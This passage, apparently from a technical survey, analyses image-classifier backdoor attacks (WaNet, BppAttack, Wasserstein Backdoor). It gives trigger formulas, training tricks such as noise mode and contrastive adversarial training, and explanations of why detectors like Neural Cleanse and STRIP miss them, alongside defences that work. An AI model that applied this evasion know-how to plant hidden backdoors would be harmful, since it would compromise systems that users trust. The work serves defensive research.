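The function ψ divides each number by the average absolute value of all the numbers, and multiplying by s then sets the strength of the warp. For example, the draws 0.1, −0.4, 0.8 and −0.3 have an average absolute value of 0.4. Dividing them by 0.4 and multiplying by s = 0.5 gives 0.125, −0.5, 1 and −0.375, whose average absolute value is 0.5. The strength of the warp therefore does not depend on how large the draws are. The arrow stands for bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth displacements between the control points. The function φ clips displacements that would reach beyond the edge of the picture, because these would leave a suspicious black or plain border.

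Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine all 2,048 displacements in a 32-by-32 image. If M counts pixels, as their description of the sampling suggests, the control points move half a pixel on average in each direction.

The position p + M(p) usually falls between pixels, so WaNet takes a weighted average of the nearest ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. Suppose four neighbouring pixels across the edge of a traffic sign have the values 40, 40, 200 and 200, and each new pixel takes its value from a point 0.3 of a pixel further to the right in the old picture. The second pixel becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 88, while the first and third keep their values. The warp changes pixels mainly along edges and leaves flat areas unchanged. The attacker uses the same field M for every picture, both in training and in the attack, but edges lie in different places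 in different pictures, so the trigger's pixel changes are input-dependent.

Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler transformations, such as rotating, shearing or tilting the whole picture, because camera movement produces these naturally and a clean photograph could look just like a triggered one. An uneven elastic warp rarely arises that way but still looks natural. They found the effect almost invisible with k below 6 and s below 0.75. When they reduced k or s too far, the attack success rate fell, because the warped pictures looked almost the same as clean ones and their labels acted like labelling errors in training.

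### Noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, on a mixture of clean pictures and warped pictures with the attacker's label. Clean accuracy and attack success were both high, but Neural Cleanse flagged the models because the triggers it reconstructed for the target class were unusually small. For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the smallest trigger for a clean model was a large, airplane-like shape, while the one for the WaNet model was a much smaller set of scattered points. The network had learned to respond to small traces that the warp leaves in individual pixels rather than to the warp itself, and a mask and pattern can imitate those traces.

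Resampling probably leaves such traces, because averaging neighbouring pixels blurs a picture slightly. In this training set, only pictures with the attacker's label had been resampled. A network could fit all the labels by detecting the blur, whatever the shape of the warp.

To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added a third kind of training example. For each clean picture x with label y, the training procedure chooses one of three modes at random:

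| Mode | Probability | Picture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | x, unchanged | y |
| Attack | 0.1 | x warped with M | the attacker's label, c(y) |
| Noise | 0.2 | x warped with M plus random displacements | y |

In noise mode, every pixel gets its own extra displacement, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in the formula, although the noise is described as Gaussian in the text. The average size of these displacements is 0.5, about the same as the warp itself. The resulting pictures are also resampled but keep their correct labels, and they outnumber attack pictures two to one. Traces of resampling alone therefore no longer predict the attacker's label, and the network has to learn to distinguish M from a disturbed version of M.

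With noise mode, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" became large again and resembled the clean model's. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the network. Nguyen and Tran saw the same difference on MNIST and GTSRB and with another target class. On CelebA, all the reconstructed triggers, including those for clean models, were too small and sparse for a person to interpret.

The models with and without noise mode had similar clean accuracy and attack success, so neither number indicates which rule a network has learned. To evade Neural Cleanse, an attacker needs a warping trigger and also has to stop the network from learning a simpler substitute. Nguyen and Tran did this by altering about 30% of the training examples, making new random choices throughout training. This is easy for an attacker who runs the training, but not for one who can alter only a small part of a dataset.

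### The original results

The table gives Nguyen and Tran's results for both types of attack. The noise columns show how often the model correctly labeled pictures with a noise-mode warp.

| Dataset | All-to-one: clean accuracy | Attack success | Noise accuracy | All-to-all: clean accuracy | Attack success | Noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 99.44% | 95.90% | 94.34% |
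| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.73% | 78.58% | 76.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the all-to-one model assigned 99.55% of pictures warped with M to the target class. It classified 93.55% of pictures correctly under other warps, only 0.6 percentage points below its accuracy on clean pictures, so it had learned something quite specific to M. But those other warps all contain rough, pixel-by-pixel noise, so these figures do not show how the model would respond to a different smooth field. The high success rate did not depend on a lucky choice of M, as it averaged 99.40% across eight CIFAR-10 models with eight random fields, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

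To test whether people notice the warp, Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic signs from GTSRB, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 people to judge which of the 50 pictures were genuine. They repeated this for four earlier triggers and explained to the participants beforehand how each attack works. For WaNet, 28.0% of the 2,000 answers were wrong. The error rates were 7.7% for a trigger that imitates reflections in glass, 7.4% for a patch, 5.7% for Blend and 2.6% for a pattern of wavy stripes.

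WaNet was much harder to spot than the earlier triggers, but it was not invisible. Participants identified 61.4% of the warped signs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the pictures they caught most often, a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge was slightly curved. Doan and colleagues point out the same weakness and found that a considerable number of WaNet pictures could fail a close inspection. Traffic signs are probably a hard case for the attack because people know what shape they should have, whereas a small bend in the outline of a frog would be harder to recognise as a fault.

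Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target class. The backdoor evidently still works despite the blur, glare and change of resolution from a camera. But the displayed pictures were already warped, so an attacker who wants to trigger the backdoor through a street camera would need to put up a warped sign or image, which takes more effort than sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign.

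### Why four detectors failed

Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that send every picture to the same class. In the earlier example, the warp changed a pixel from 40 to 88 because its neighbour had the value 200. If the neighbour had been 10, the same warp would have changed the pixel to 31. Neural Cleanse can only move a pixel towards a colour that is the same in all pictures, so it cannot reproduce this dependence on neighbours. If the network has also learned no simple substitute, the search finds only a large pattern that overwrites much of the picture, as it would in a clean model. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the clean models. Doan and colleagues later confirmed that WaNet passes this test with both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. The all-to-all result is weaker evidence of stealth, because Neural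 Cleanse is not designed for such attacks.

STRIP relies on the trigger still working after another picture is overlaid on the input. WaNet's warp consists of small shifts in the picture's own edges, and the overlay covers those edges with others that have not moved. The backdoor then stops working, and the model's predictions become as uncertain as they would be for a clean picture. Nguyen and Tran found similar ranges of entropy for clean and warped pictures. Noise mode may contribute, since it trains the network to ignore disturbed versions of M, but they reported the comparison with and without it only for Neural Cleanse.

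WaNet warps the whole image, so there is no compact trigger region for a Grad-CAM heatmap to highlight. Nguyen and Tran show only example heatmaps, in which WaNet models look like clean ones. They did not run SentiNet or Februus, the defences that use such heatmaps.

Fine-Pruning switches off neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. Nguyen and Tran plotted clean accuracy and attack success as they removed more neurons. Clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, so a defender could not have removed the backdoor and kept a useful model. They concluded that WaNet has no small group of dominant backdoor neurons. This seems plausible because the trigger is made of displaced edges, and classifying clean pictures also requires neurons that respond to edges.

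The result may depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested a data-only version of WaNet on CIFAR-10. Fine-Pruning reduced attack success to 1.9%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 82.6%, a loss few users would accept.

### Do triggered pictures separate in the features?

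Nguyen and Tran left dataset-cleaning methods out of their main tests, but they checked in an appendix whether WaNet leaves a spectral signature. They took 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 images and measured how strongly each image's features correlated with the top singular vector. The histograms for the two groups overlapped so much that Nguyen and Tran called the groups "completely inseparable". They suggested that a few dominant backdoor neurons cause the separation between clean and triggered images in older attacks, and that WaNet has no such neurons.

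Doan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They also controlled the training and used Nguyen and Tran's settings, so the two groups studied very similar models. Doan and colleagues plotted the features with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. WaNet's triggered pictures appeared "completely separated" from the clean pictures with the same predicted label. They also computed Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of points would have to move to match another. On CIFAR-10, the distance between triggered and clean features was 0.253 for the all-to-one attack, compared with 0.027 between two random halves of the clean data. For the all-to-all attack, it was 0.471.

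From this, Doan and colleagues concluded that WaNet, like BadNets, does not pass Activation Clustering. They published clustering scores for BadNets and for their own attack, but only the plots and distances for WaNet. These clearly show that the features differ, but not how many triggered pictures the detector would have found.

Both findings can be correct because the two detectors use the features differently. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines them, scores pictures along a single direction for spectral signatures and searches for two groups in ten dimensions for activation clustering. Suppose 19% of the pictures carry the trigger, as in Nguyen and Tran's test, and their features lie 20 units away from the clean ones in a direction where each group has a variance of 4. The gap adds 0.19 × 0.81 × 20², or about 62, so the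 total variance in that direction is about 66. If the pictures also vary in another direction with a variance of 80, perhaps because of their backgrounds, the top singular vector lies along that second direction and the histograms overlap. The groups are still ten standard deviations apart in the first direction, and the best division into two clusters separates them. The missing spectral signature therefore shows that the trigger does not dominate the main direction of variation, but triggered pictures may still be separate in other directions.

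In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues used the data-only version at a 2% poisoning rate, and their t-SNE plot shows a clear gap between poisoned and clean pictures. They do not mention any noise-mode pictures. If they used none, the network could learn the simple pixel traces that Nguyen and Tran had tried to suppress, and such a shortcut tends to separate the features of poisoned and clean pictures. The plot is therefore weak evidence about the original attack, but it is relevant to anyone who trains on data from an untrusted source.

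In their 2022 comparison of detectors, Qi and colleagues measured how well four feature-based methods could remove the poisoned pictures from a data-only WaNet attack. The table gives each method's elimination rate (the share of poisoned pictures it removed) and sacrifice rate (the share of clean pictures it removed).

| Detector | CIFAR-10: elimination / sacrifice | GTSRB: elimination / sacrifice |
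|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 94.8% / 3.8% | 0% / 3.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 87.2% / 48.0% | 54.0% / 49.7% |
| SCAn | 87.7% / 0% | 93.1% / 1.6% |
| SPECTRE | 88.7% / 22.7% | 0% / 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering worked well, and the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time against a model retrained on the remaining pictures. Spectral Signatures also found most of the poison, but it discarded almost half of the clean data. On GTSRB, Spectral Signatures did hardly better than removing half of the pictures at random, which fits Nguyen and Tran's observation that the top direction reveals little. Activation Clustering found no poison on GTSRB. But the features of poisoned and clean pictures must have differed, because SCAn removed 93.1% of the poison from the same dataset. The GTSRB attack was also weaker, with a success rate of 70%, so part of the difference between the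 datasets may be because the model learned the backdoor less well.

The way WaNet's poisoned pictures cluster may also explain the failure. Tajalli and colleagues found that these pictures split into subgroups by original class, so that warped trucks, for example, lie near other warped trucks. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) similarly reports that WaNet pictures keep more of their original content in the features than Blend pictures do and form a less compact cluster. A method that divides a class into exactly two groups may then cut between subgroups instead of between poisoned and clean pictures. GTSRB allows for many more subgroups because it has 43 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, but none of these studies tested whether this caused the failure.

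*FLARE* (2024), a study of how to remove poisoned pictures from datasets, provides a counterexample. Its t-SNE plots of an all-to-all WaNet attack on CIFAR-10 show no evident separation in most of the network's layers. Doan and colleagues had found their largest CIFAR-10 distance for WaNet with an all-to-all attack, but they measured it only in the layer just before the output. t-SNE also distorts distances, so a difference between two plots is weaker evidence of a contradiction than a difference between two detection rates would be.

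WaNet usually leaves a trace in the features, but the trace is spread out, and some detectors miss it. A company that trains on suspect data should not rely on Spectral Signatures alone. Of the four methods in the table, only SCAn worked on both datasets without discarding much clean data. The buyer of a finished WaNet model can record the features of some clean pictures and compare each new input's features with them. The distances Doan and colleagues measured suggest this comparison could expose the trigger even when Neural Cleanse and STRIP find nothing.

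## BppAttack: reduced colour depth as trigger

BppAttack changes only the shades in a picture and, unlike WaNet, does not shift the edges. Wang and colleagues chose to reduce colour depth, the number of bits that store each colour, because research on human vision suggests that people barely notice a small reduction. The name comes from "bits per pixel".

### From 256 shades to 32

An ordinary picture uses 8 bits for each colour of each pixel, which allows 256 values. BppAttack rounds each value to the nearest of a smaller set of levels, an operation called quantisation. If the original has m bits and the new picture has d bits, the rule for a value x is

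T(x) = round(x / (2ᵐ − 1) × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × (2ᵐ − 1)

With m = 8 and d = 5, the default, there are 32 levels, numbered 0 to 31. A value of 100 gives 100 / 255 × 31 = 12.16, which rounds to level 12 and converts back to 12 / 31 × 255, or about 98.7. The levels are 8.2 apart, so rounding changes no value by more than about 4.1. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed high for d up to 6 and fell at 7, where rounding changes no value by more than about 1 and the network can hardly distinguish the reduced-colour image from the original.

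Rounding shows most in areas that change smoothly, such as a sky. If the values rise gradually from 95 to 110, the rounded picture has a flat strip at 98.7 beside another at 106.9, and a viewer may notice the edge between them. Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a technique from the 1970s, removes such bands by passing rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. After rounding each pixel, it subtracts the new value from the old one and adds the difference to neighbours it has not yet processed, with 7/16 going to the right, 5/16 below, 3/16 below left and 1/16 below right.

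In a flat area with the value 100, the first pixel becomes 98.7, leaving an error of 1.3. These errors accumulate until they push a pixel above 102.8, and that pixel then rounds up to 106.9. About one pixel in six ends up at the higher level, so the area still averages 100. From a normal distance, the pixels blend into the original shade. Individual pixels can now move further, by up to about 8.2, because a pixel can receive an accumulated error of up to 4.1 and its own rounding can add another 4.1.

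### Why the trigger differs from picture to picture

The same rule applies to every pixel, but its effect depends on the pixel's original value. It lowers 100 by 1.3 and raises 103 by 3.9, because 103 is closer to level 13. With dithering, the effect also depends on the surrounding pixels. Adding the changes computed for a truck image to a frog image would leave most of the frog image's values between levels, so the result would not be a quantised picture.

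As with WaNet, Neural Cleanse cannot reproduce such changes with one shared pattern. Suppose the trigger lowers a pixel from 100 in one picture and raises the same pixel from 103 in another. The pattern's colour at that point would have to be both below 100 and above 103, which is impossible. The search can still succeed if the network has also learned a simpler substitute for the trigger, as the first WaNet models had.

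Two attacks from 2020 already varied the trigger from picture to picture, but both need an extra neural network to produce it. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator g together with the classifier. The generator takes a picture and returns a pattern made for it. To keep it from settling on one pattern for all pictures, they added the term

‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

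to the training loss. This becomes large when two different pictures x and x' receive similar patterns. They also gave some training pictures a pattern made for another picture and kept the correct label, a "cross-trigger" mode that serves the same purpose as WaNet's later noise mode.

The resulting CIFAR-10 model assigned 99.32% of pictures with their own trigger to the target class, and correctly classified 88.16% of pictures with a trigger made for another. When Nguyen and Tran left out the cross-trigger examples, accuracy on pictures with another picture's trigger fell to about 10%. A trigger made for one picture then worked on almost any other, and Neural Cleanse caught the model easily, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Varying the pattern is therefore not enough, because the model must also ignore triggers made for other pictures. Wang and colleagues include this requirement in their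 definition of BppAttack's goals, but they report no cross-trigger accuracy.

The input-aware patterns are easy to see, and their inventors call them unnatural. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, made theirs harder to see, in an attack now known as ISSBA. They trained an encoder to hide a short text string in a picture as faint noise, and a decoder to read the string back. The noise differs from picture to picture although the string stays the same. ISSBA is a data-only attack, in which the attacker gives the encoded pictures the target label and adds them to the training data, at a rate of 10% in their experiments. When a victim trains a network on this data in the normal way, the network learns to associate the hidden string with the target class.

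BppAttack replaces the extra network with a formula, which saves time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on 200 ImageNet classes, training ISSBA's encoder and decoder took 450 minutes, while BppAttack added 78 minutes to the classifier's training. The success rates were almost the same, at 99.54% for ISSBA and 99.78% for BppAttack. But unlike ISSBA, BppAttack requires the attacker to control the training.

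### Contrastive adversarial training

BppAttack needs that control because its trigger is faint. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary training has trouble converging on the trigger, and the network learns an imprecise version of it. Such a network may react to small changes other than quantisation, and any of those changes could reveal the backdoor to a detector.

BppAttack addresses this problem with adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes computed to mislead a particular model. For example, if the target class is "airplane", a standard method called projected gradient descent can adjust the pixels of a clean frog picture in many small steps. Each step goes in a direction that raises the model's score for "airplane", while the total change stays within a set limit. The result still looks like a frog and has no quantisation trigger, but the current model classifies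 it as an airplane.

Training then uses this picture as a negative example, which the model must learn to keep apart from the target class. A contrastive learning loss pulls the features of examples with the same label together and pushes those of other examples away. The model must now group a quantised frog image with the airplanes, but not a frog image with some other small disturbance, so it has to respond to the quantisation specifically. WaNet's noise mode uses random disturbances for this purpose, whereas BppAttack searches for changes that fool the current model. Neural Cleanse also searches for changes that lead to the target class, so this training removes some of the shortcuts it would find.

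Wang and colleagues tested the effect of contrastive adversarial training by training two CIFAR-10 models with the same trigger, one with this method and one with ordinary training. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was above its threshold of 2 for the ordinarily trained model and below it for the other. As with WaNet, the trigger alone did not hide the backdoor. With only one model of each kind, the experiment is weak evidence of how reliably the method works, but it suggests that an attacker who can poison the data with this trigger but cannot change the training should be easier to catch.

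### The 2022 results

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without attack | All-to-one: clean accuracy | Attack success | All-to-all: clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 99.36% | 99.79% | 99.25% | 98.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.88% | 94.54% | 99.91% | 94.73% | 94.32% |
| GTSRB | 99.31% | 99.25% | 99.96% | 99.46% | 99.29% |
| CelebA | 79.14% | 79.06% | 99.99% | 78.84% | 78.72% |

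The attack lowers clean accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also attacked four other network designs on CIFAR-10, with success rates of at least 99.97%. However, with a 5% poisoning rate on the same dataset, Tajalli and colleagues measured success rates of 99.8% on a ResNet, 59.5% on VGG16, an older convolutional design, and 3.5% on a small vision transformer, where the backdoor had evidently failed.

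Wang and colleagues also repeated the WaNet study of triggered traffic signs, again with 40 people. The table shows how often they answered wrongly.

| Attack | Triggered signs | Clean signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Blend | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| WaNet | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

The WaNet result is close to the 28.0% in WaNet's own study, so the two experiments seem comparable. For BppAttack, participants did no better than chance.

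Measurements of the pixels mostly support this. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found that BppAttack left the smallest traces in the input. On CIFAR-100, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes, was 40.5 decibels, against 30.2 for WaNet. However, *3S-Attack* (2025), which presents a rival attack, gives BppAttack only 20.06 decibels on CIFAR-10. That corresponds to a typical change of about 25 on the 255-point scale, which is impossible with 32 levels but roughly what rounding to four levels would produce.

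The two studies were therefore probably measuring different triggers under the same name. The version of BppAttack in the shared software library BackdoorBench, *attack.Bpp*, lets users set the number of levels and turn dithering on or off. Tajalli and colleagues used this library's version, and their pixel error on CIFAR-100 is almost exactly what rounding to 32 levels without dithering would give, so their results may apply to a slightly simpler trigger than the original.

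The studies also disagree about MNIST. *3S-Attack* leaves out BppAttack there on the grounds that it produces invalid pixel values, while Wang and colleagues report 99.79% success. The quantisation formula always produces valid values, but passing rounding errors to neighbouring pixels can temporarily push values out of range if the software does not clip them. The formula leaves pure black and pure white unchanged, so the trigger on a handwritten digit consists mainly of changes to the grey edges of the strokes.

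### Tests against the older detectors

Neural Cleanse did not flag the BppAttack models, for the reasons above. STRIP found similar ranges of entropy for clean and backdoored models. STRIP's overlays move pixel values off the 32 levels, so the blended picture is no longer quantised. For example, the average of 98.7 and 57 is 77.9, which falls between the levels at 74.0 and 82.3. As with WaNet, example Grad-CAM heatmaps of clean and backdoored models looked alike, but the evidence does not include a full run of SentiNet or Februus.

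Fine-Pruning could not separate the backdoor from normal behaviour on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. As Wang and colleagues removed neurons, attack success stayed close to or above clean accuracy on all three. On CelebA, attack success fell slightly below clean accuracy but stayed above 50%.

The evidence that BppAttack stays hidden in a model's features is weaker. Wang and colleagues computed spectral signatures for 900 clean and 100 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, and the scores did not separate the two groups. However, this test covers only the main direction of variation. Tajalli and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of the features and used a silhouette score to measure how well the groups separated on it. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BppAttack scored 0.50, higher than WaNet at 0.38 and about the same as BadNets, which uses a visible white patch, at 0.51.

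Universal Litmus Patterns checks finished models for backdoors by comparing them with known examples. The defender collects many clean and backdoored models and optimises a few artificial pictures until the models' outputs on them show which models are backdoored. A suspect model can then be classified by its outputs on the same pictures. Wang and colleagues made the patterns with 500 clean and 500 poisoned VGG models, then tested five VGG models with BppAttack backdoors, and all five passed as clean. They attribute this to the method's assumption that the trigger is a small patch. That is plausible, but five models are very few. A detector that catches 45% of such models would still miss five in a row about one time in twenty. They also do not give the attack success rates of these five models, and the later result on VGG16 suggests that some of the backdoors could have been weak.

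For Neural Attention Distillation, they assumed that the defender has 5% of the clean training data.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: before / after | Attack success: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.54% / 39.14% | 99.91% / 12.07% |
| GTSRB | 99.25% / 14.21% | 99.96% / 2.15% |
| CelebA | 79.06% / 67.52% | 99.99% / 47.89% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that BppAttack resists the defence, but only the CelebA result shows a backdoor surviving in a model that still works reasonably well. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the remaining success rates are close to those of random guessing among 10 and 43 classes, so the backdoor was practically gone. The defence failed there because it ruined the model. It is unclear whether BppAttack caused the damage, since the researchers do not report what the same settings do to a clean model.

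### Checking the colour depth

Wang and colleagues concede that a defence based on checking colour depth could potentially detect their attack. A simple program that counts the distinct values in each colour channel could be enough, even though 40 trained people could not see the trigger. One channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and in a photograph these usually take far more than 32 different values. After BppAttack with d = 5, they take at most 32. Dithering does not help the attacker, because it only changes which of the 32 levels a pixel gets.

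The count would raise false alarms for graphics and scans that already have few colours. Resizing or JPEG compression after the attack would fill in values between the levels and could hide the trigger from the count, though it might also stop the trigger from working. Wang and colleagues considered JPEG pictures only for retraining. With the help of another technique, their backdoor kept a success rate of 86.52% after a user fine-tuned the model on 5,000 compressed pictures.

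Published tests of a colour-depth check on BppAttack are hard to find, and none of the ten defences that Tajalli and colleagues ran includes one. Other researchers have tried to destroy different triggers by reducing the colour depth of incoming pictures, with little success. Nguyen and Tran found that at 3 bits per colour their input-aware backdoor still worked on 98.76% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while clean accuracy fell from 94.65% to 85.81%. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) reports that the reduction also failed to stop an attack on models that turn one image into another. Against BppAttack this defence could do harm, because reducing every incoming picture to 5 bits would add the trigger to all of them.

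Anyone can apply BppAttack's formula, whereas WaNet's warp depends on random numbers that only the attacker knows. The buyer of a finished model could therefore test it by reducing the colour depth of some clean pictures, trying each value of d with and without dithering, and checking how the predictions change. At 5 bits, a clean model's predictions should stay nearly the same. The CIFAR-10 model in the 2022 experiments would assign almost every picture to the target class, and an all-to-all model would shift most predictions to the next class.

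This test works only if the buyer thinks to check colour depth. MMBD, a later detector, works even if the buyer does not suspect colour depth. It looks for a class whose score an optimiser can push unusually far above the others. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, it detected 66% of BppAttack models, and an improved version in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) detected 88%.

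## Wasserstein Backdoor: making triggered and clean features match

WaNet and BppAttack apply a fixed formula to every picture. In Wasserstein Backdoor, a neural network learns the trigger during training, and a penalty discourages triggers that give pictures unusual features. The learned trigger comes from an earlier attack called LIRA, and the penalty comes from another called Adversarial Embedding.

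### LIRA and Adversarial Embedding

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, trained a classifier together with a generator, a second network that designs the trigger. The generator g takes a picture x and returns a faint noise pattern made for that picture:

T(x) = x + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ ε at every pixel

The limit ε applies to the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value, and is set to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about 1.3 steps on the 255-point scale. The all-to-one attack's success rate rounded to 100% on all four datasets. In a repeat of the traffic-sign study, 40 people gave wrong answers 50.4% of the time for Wasserstein Backdoor, compared with 28.0% for WaNet.

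Later measurements by Doan and colleagues contradict their argument that such faint noise would hardly change the features. On CIFAR-10, they found a distance of 0.261 between the features of LIRA's triggered pictures and those of clean pictures with the same predicted label, slightly more than WaNet's 0.253. A classifier that has to give two almost identical pictures different labels must amplify the tiny difference between them, and nothing in LIRA's training makes the amplified result look like a clean picture of the target class.

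Adversarial Embedding, from 2020, works on the features directly. It adds a discriminator, a network trained to classify pictures as triggered or clean from their features alone. The classifier learns its usual task and the backdoor, and also learns to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. If the discriminator does no better than chance, other detectors that use the same features should also perform poorly. However, a weak discriminator may miss differences that a better detector would find.

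### Training the generator and the classifier together

Wasserstein Backdoor keeps LIRA's generator and replaces the discriminator with a formula for the distance between two sets of features. Write L for the classification error and R for that distance. The classifier minimises

½ Σ L(f(x), y) + ½ Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y))

and the generator minimises

Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y)) + R(clean features, triggered features)

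The noise can change any pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 255-point scale. This is less than BppAttack, which can change a value by up to 4.1 steps even without dithering. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would require rounding the noise to whole steps, and Doan and colleagues do not report how well the backdoor survives this.

The optimisation has two levels because the best noise depends on the classifier, and the classifier trains on images that contain the noise. Suppose the target class is "airplane". The generator learns to produce noise that makes the current classifier label a truck "airplane" and gives the truck features like those of real airplanes. The classifier then trains on clean trucks labelled "truck" and noisy trucks labelled "airplane". This changes the features it computes, so the generator has to adjust.

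As printed, the formula for R compares the features of all clean pictures with those of all triggered ones. In an all-to-one attack, a perfect match would defeat the backdoor, because the last layer receives only the features and would spread the triggered pictures over all ten classes, as it does the clean ones. The comparison makes sense only if it pairs triggered pictures with clean pictures of their target class. Doan and colleagues compare features by predicted class when they measure the result.

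Training the two networks alternately works on MNIST, where a classifier needs only a few epochs (passes through the training data) to become accurate. On the harder datasets, it leaves clean accuracy too low. Doan and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages, as they had in LIRA. In Stage I, which lasts 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, they update both networks in turn. In Stage II, they freeze the generator and train only the classifier, for another 450 epochs according to the main text, although the supplement lists 1,000 epochs in total.

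The distance R appears only in the generator's objective. Once the generator stops changing, nothing in the published formula keeps the triggered and clean features close, yet they must stay close through hundreds more epochs of training. Adversarial Embedding instead penalises the classifier itself.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another of equal size. Each point in one set is paired with a different point in the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, and the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of that average.

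In one dimension, sorting both sets and pairing the points in order gives the best result. If three clean pictures lie at 1, 2 and 3 and three triggered ones at 4, 5 and 6, each pair is 3 apart, and so is the distance between the sets. Pairing them in reverse order would give gaps of 5, 3 and 1, whose squares average 11.7, for a result of 3.4. For distributions in general, the formula is

W = √( ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(z) − G⁻¹(z))² dz )

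where F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the first distribution lies, and G⁻¹(z) is the same for the second.

The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as two groups of features approach each other, so it shows whether a small change in the generator's noise has brought them closer. More common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare probabilities point by point. That divergence is infinite when the groups do not overlap, however far apart they are, so it would not reflect such a change.

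The features in the CIFAR-10 experiments have 512 dimensions, so they have no natural order to sort by. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by projecting both sets onto many lines, computing the one-dimensional distance on each, and taking the square root of the average squared distance. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains that each one-dimensional calculation reduces to sorting, and that the number of samples needed for a good estimate does not grow sharply with the dimension.

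Random lines are wasteful, though. If the two groups lie 10 units apart in one of 512 dimensions, a typical random line shows a gap of only about 0.4. Doan and colleagues say that a reliable estimate usually takes between 1,000 and 10,000 lines. They replaced the random lines with the weight vectors of the classifier's last layer, one for each class, scaled to length 1. With w꜀ for the vector of class c and |C| for the number of classes, their distance, DSWD, is

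DSWD = √( (1/|C|) Σ W(clean features · w꜀, triggered features · w꜀)² )

Suppose there are only two classes. Along the first vector, the clean pictures lie at 1, 2 and 3 and the triggered ones at 4, 5 and 6, so the distance is 3. Along the second, the two sets coincide, so the distance is 0. The combined value is √((9 + 0)/2), or about 2.12.

Apart from scaling and a constant, the projection onto w꜀ is the score that the network gives class c. DSWD therefore compares the spread of scores that triggered and clean pictures receive for each class. A triggered truck classified as an airplane would increase the distance if it had an unusually high "airplane" score or a leftover "truck" score. In 100 estimates, each from 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered pictures, DSWD varied much less than the version with random lines. On MNIST it also gave larger values, because random lines had understated the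 gap.

Other measures can serve the same purpose. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021), which presents a parallel attack, considers the sliced Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance. The last two compare how close points are to the other set with how close they are to their own.

### What ten projections leave out

DSWD can be zero even when the two sets of features differ. On CIFAR-10, the ten weight vectors cover at most 10 of the 512 feature dimensions. If every triggered picture's features moved a long way along one of the other dimensions, DSWD would stay at zero and the classifier's predictions would not change, but a detector that used all 512 dimensions would still find two groups.

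The sets can also differ within the covered dimensions. For example, if two clean images have features at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and two triggered images have features at (0, 1) and (1, 0), each set has one point at 0 and one at 1 along either axis. Both distances are therefore zero, even though the sets share no point.

Doan and colleagues present a proof that DSWD is a true distance, which would mean that it is zero only for identical distributions. The proof assumes that the projections determine the original features, but the two examples show that they need not. *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Tanguy, Flamary and Delon, 2023) shows that a fixed, finite set of points can almost surely be recovered from random one-dimensional projections if there are more projections than dimensions. For 512 features, that means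 at least 513 projections, but DSWD uses 10 on CIFAR-10 and 43 on GTSRB.

The features may also match in the remaining directions, but the penalty does not enforce this, so checking it requires measuring the trained models.

### The 2021 results

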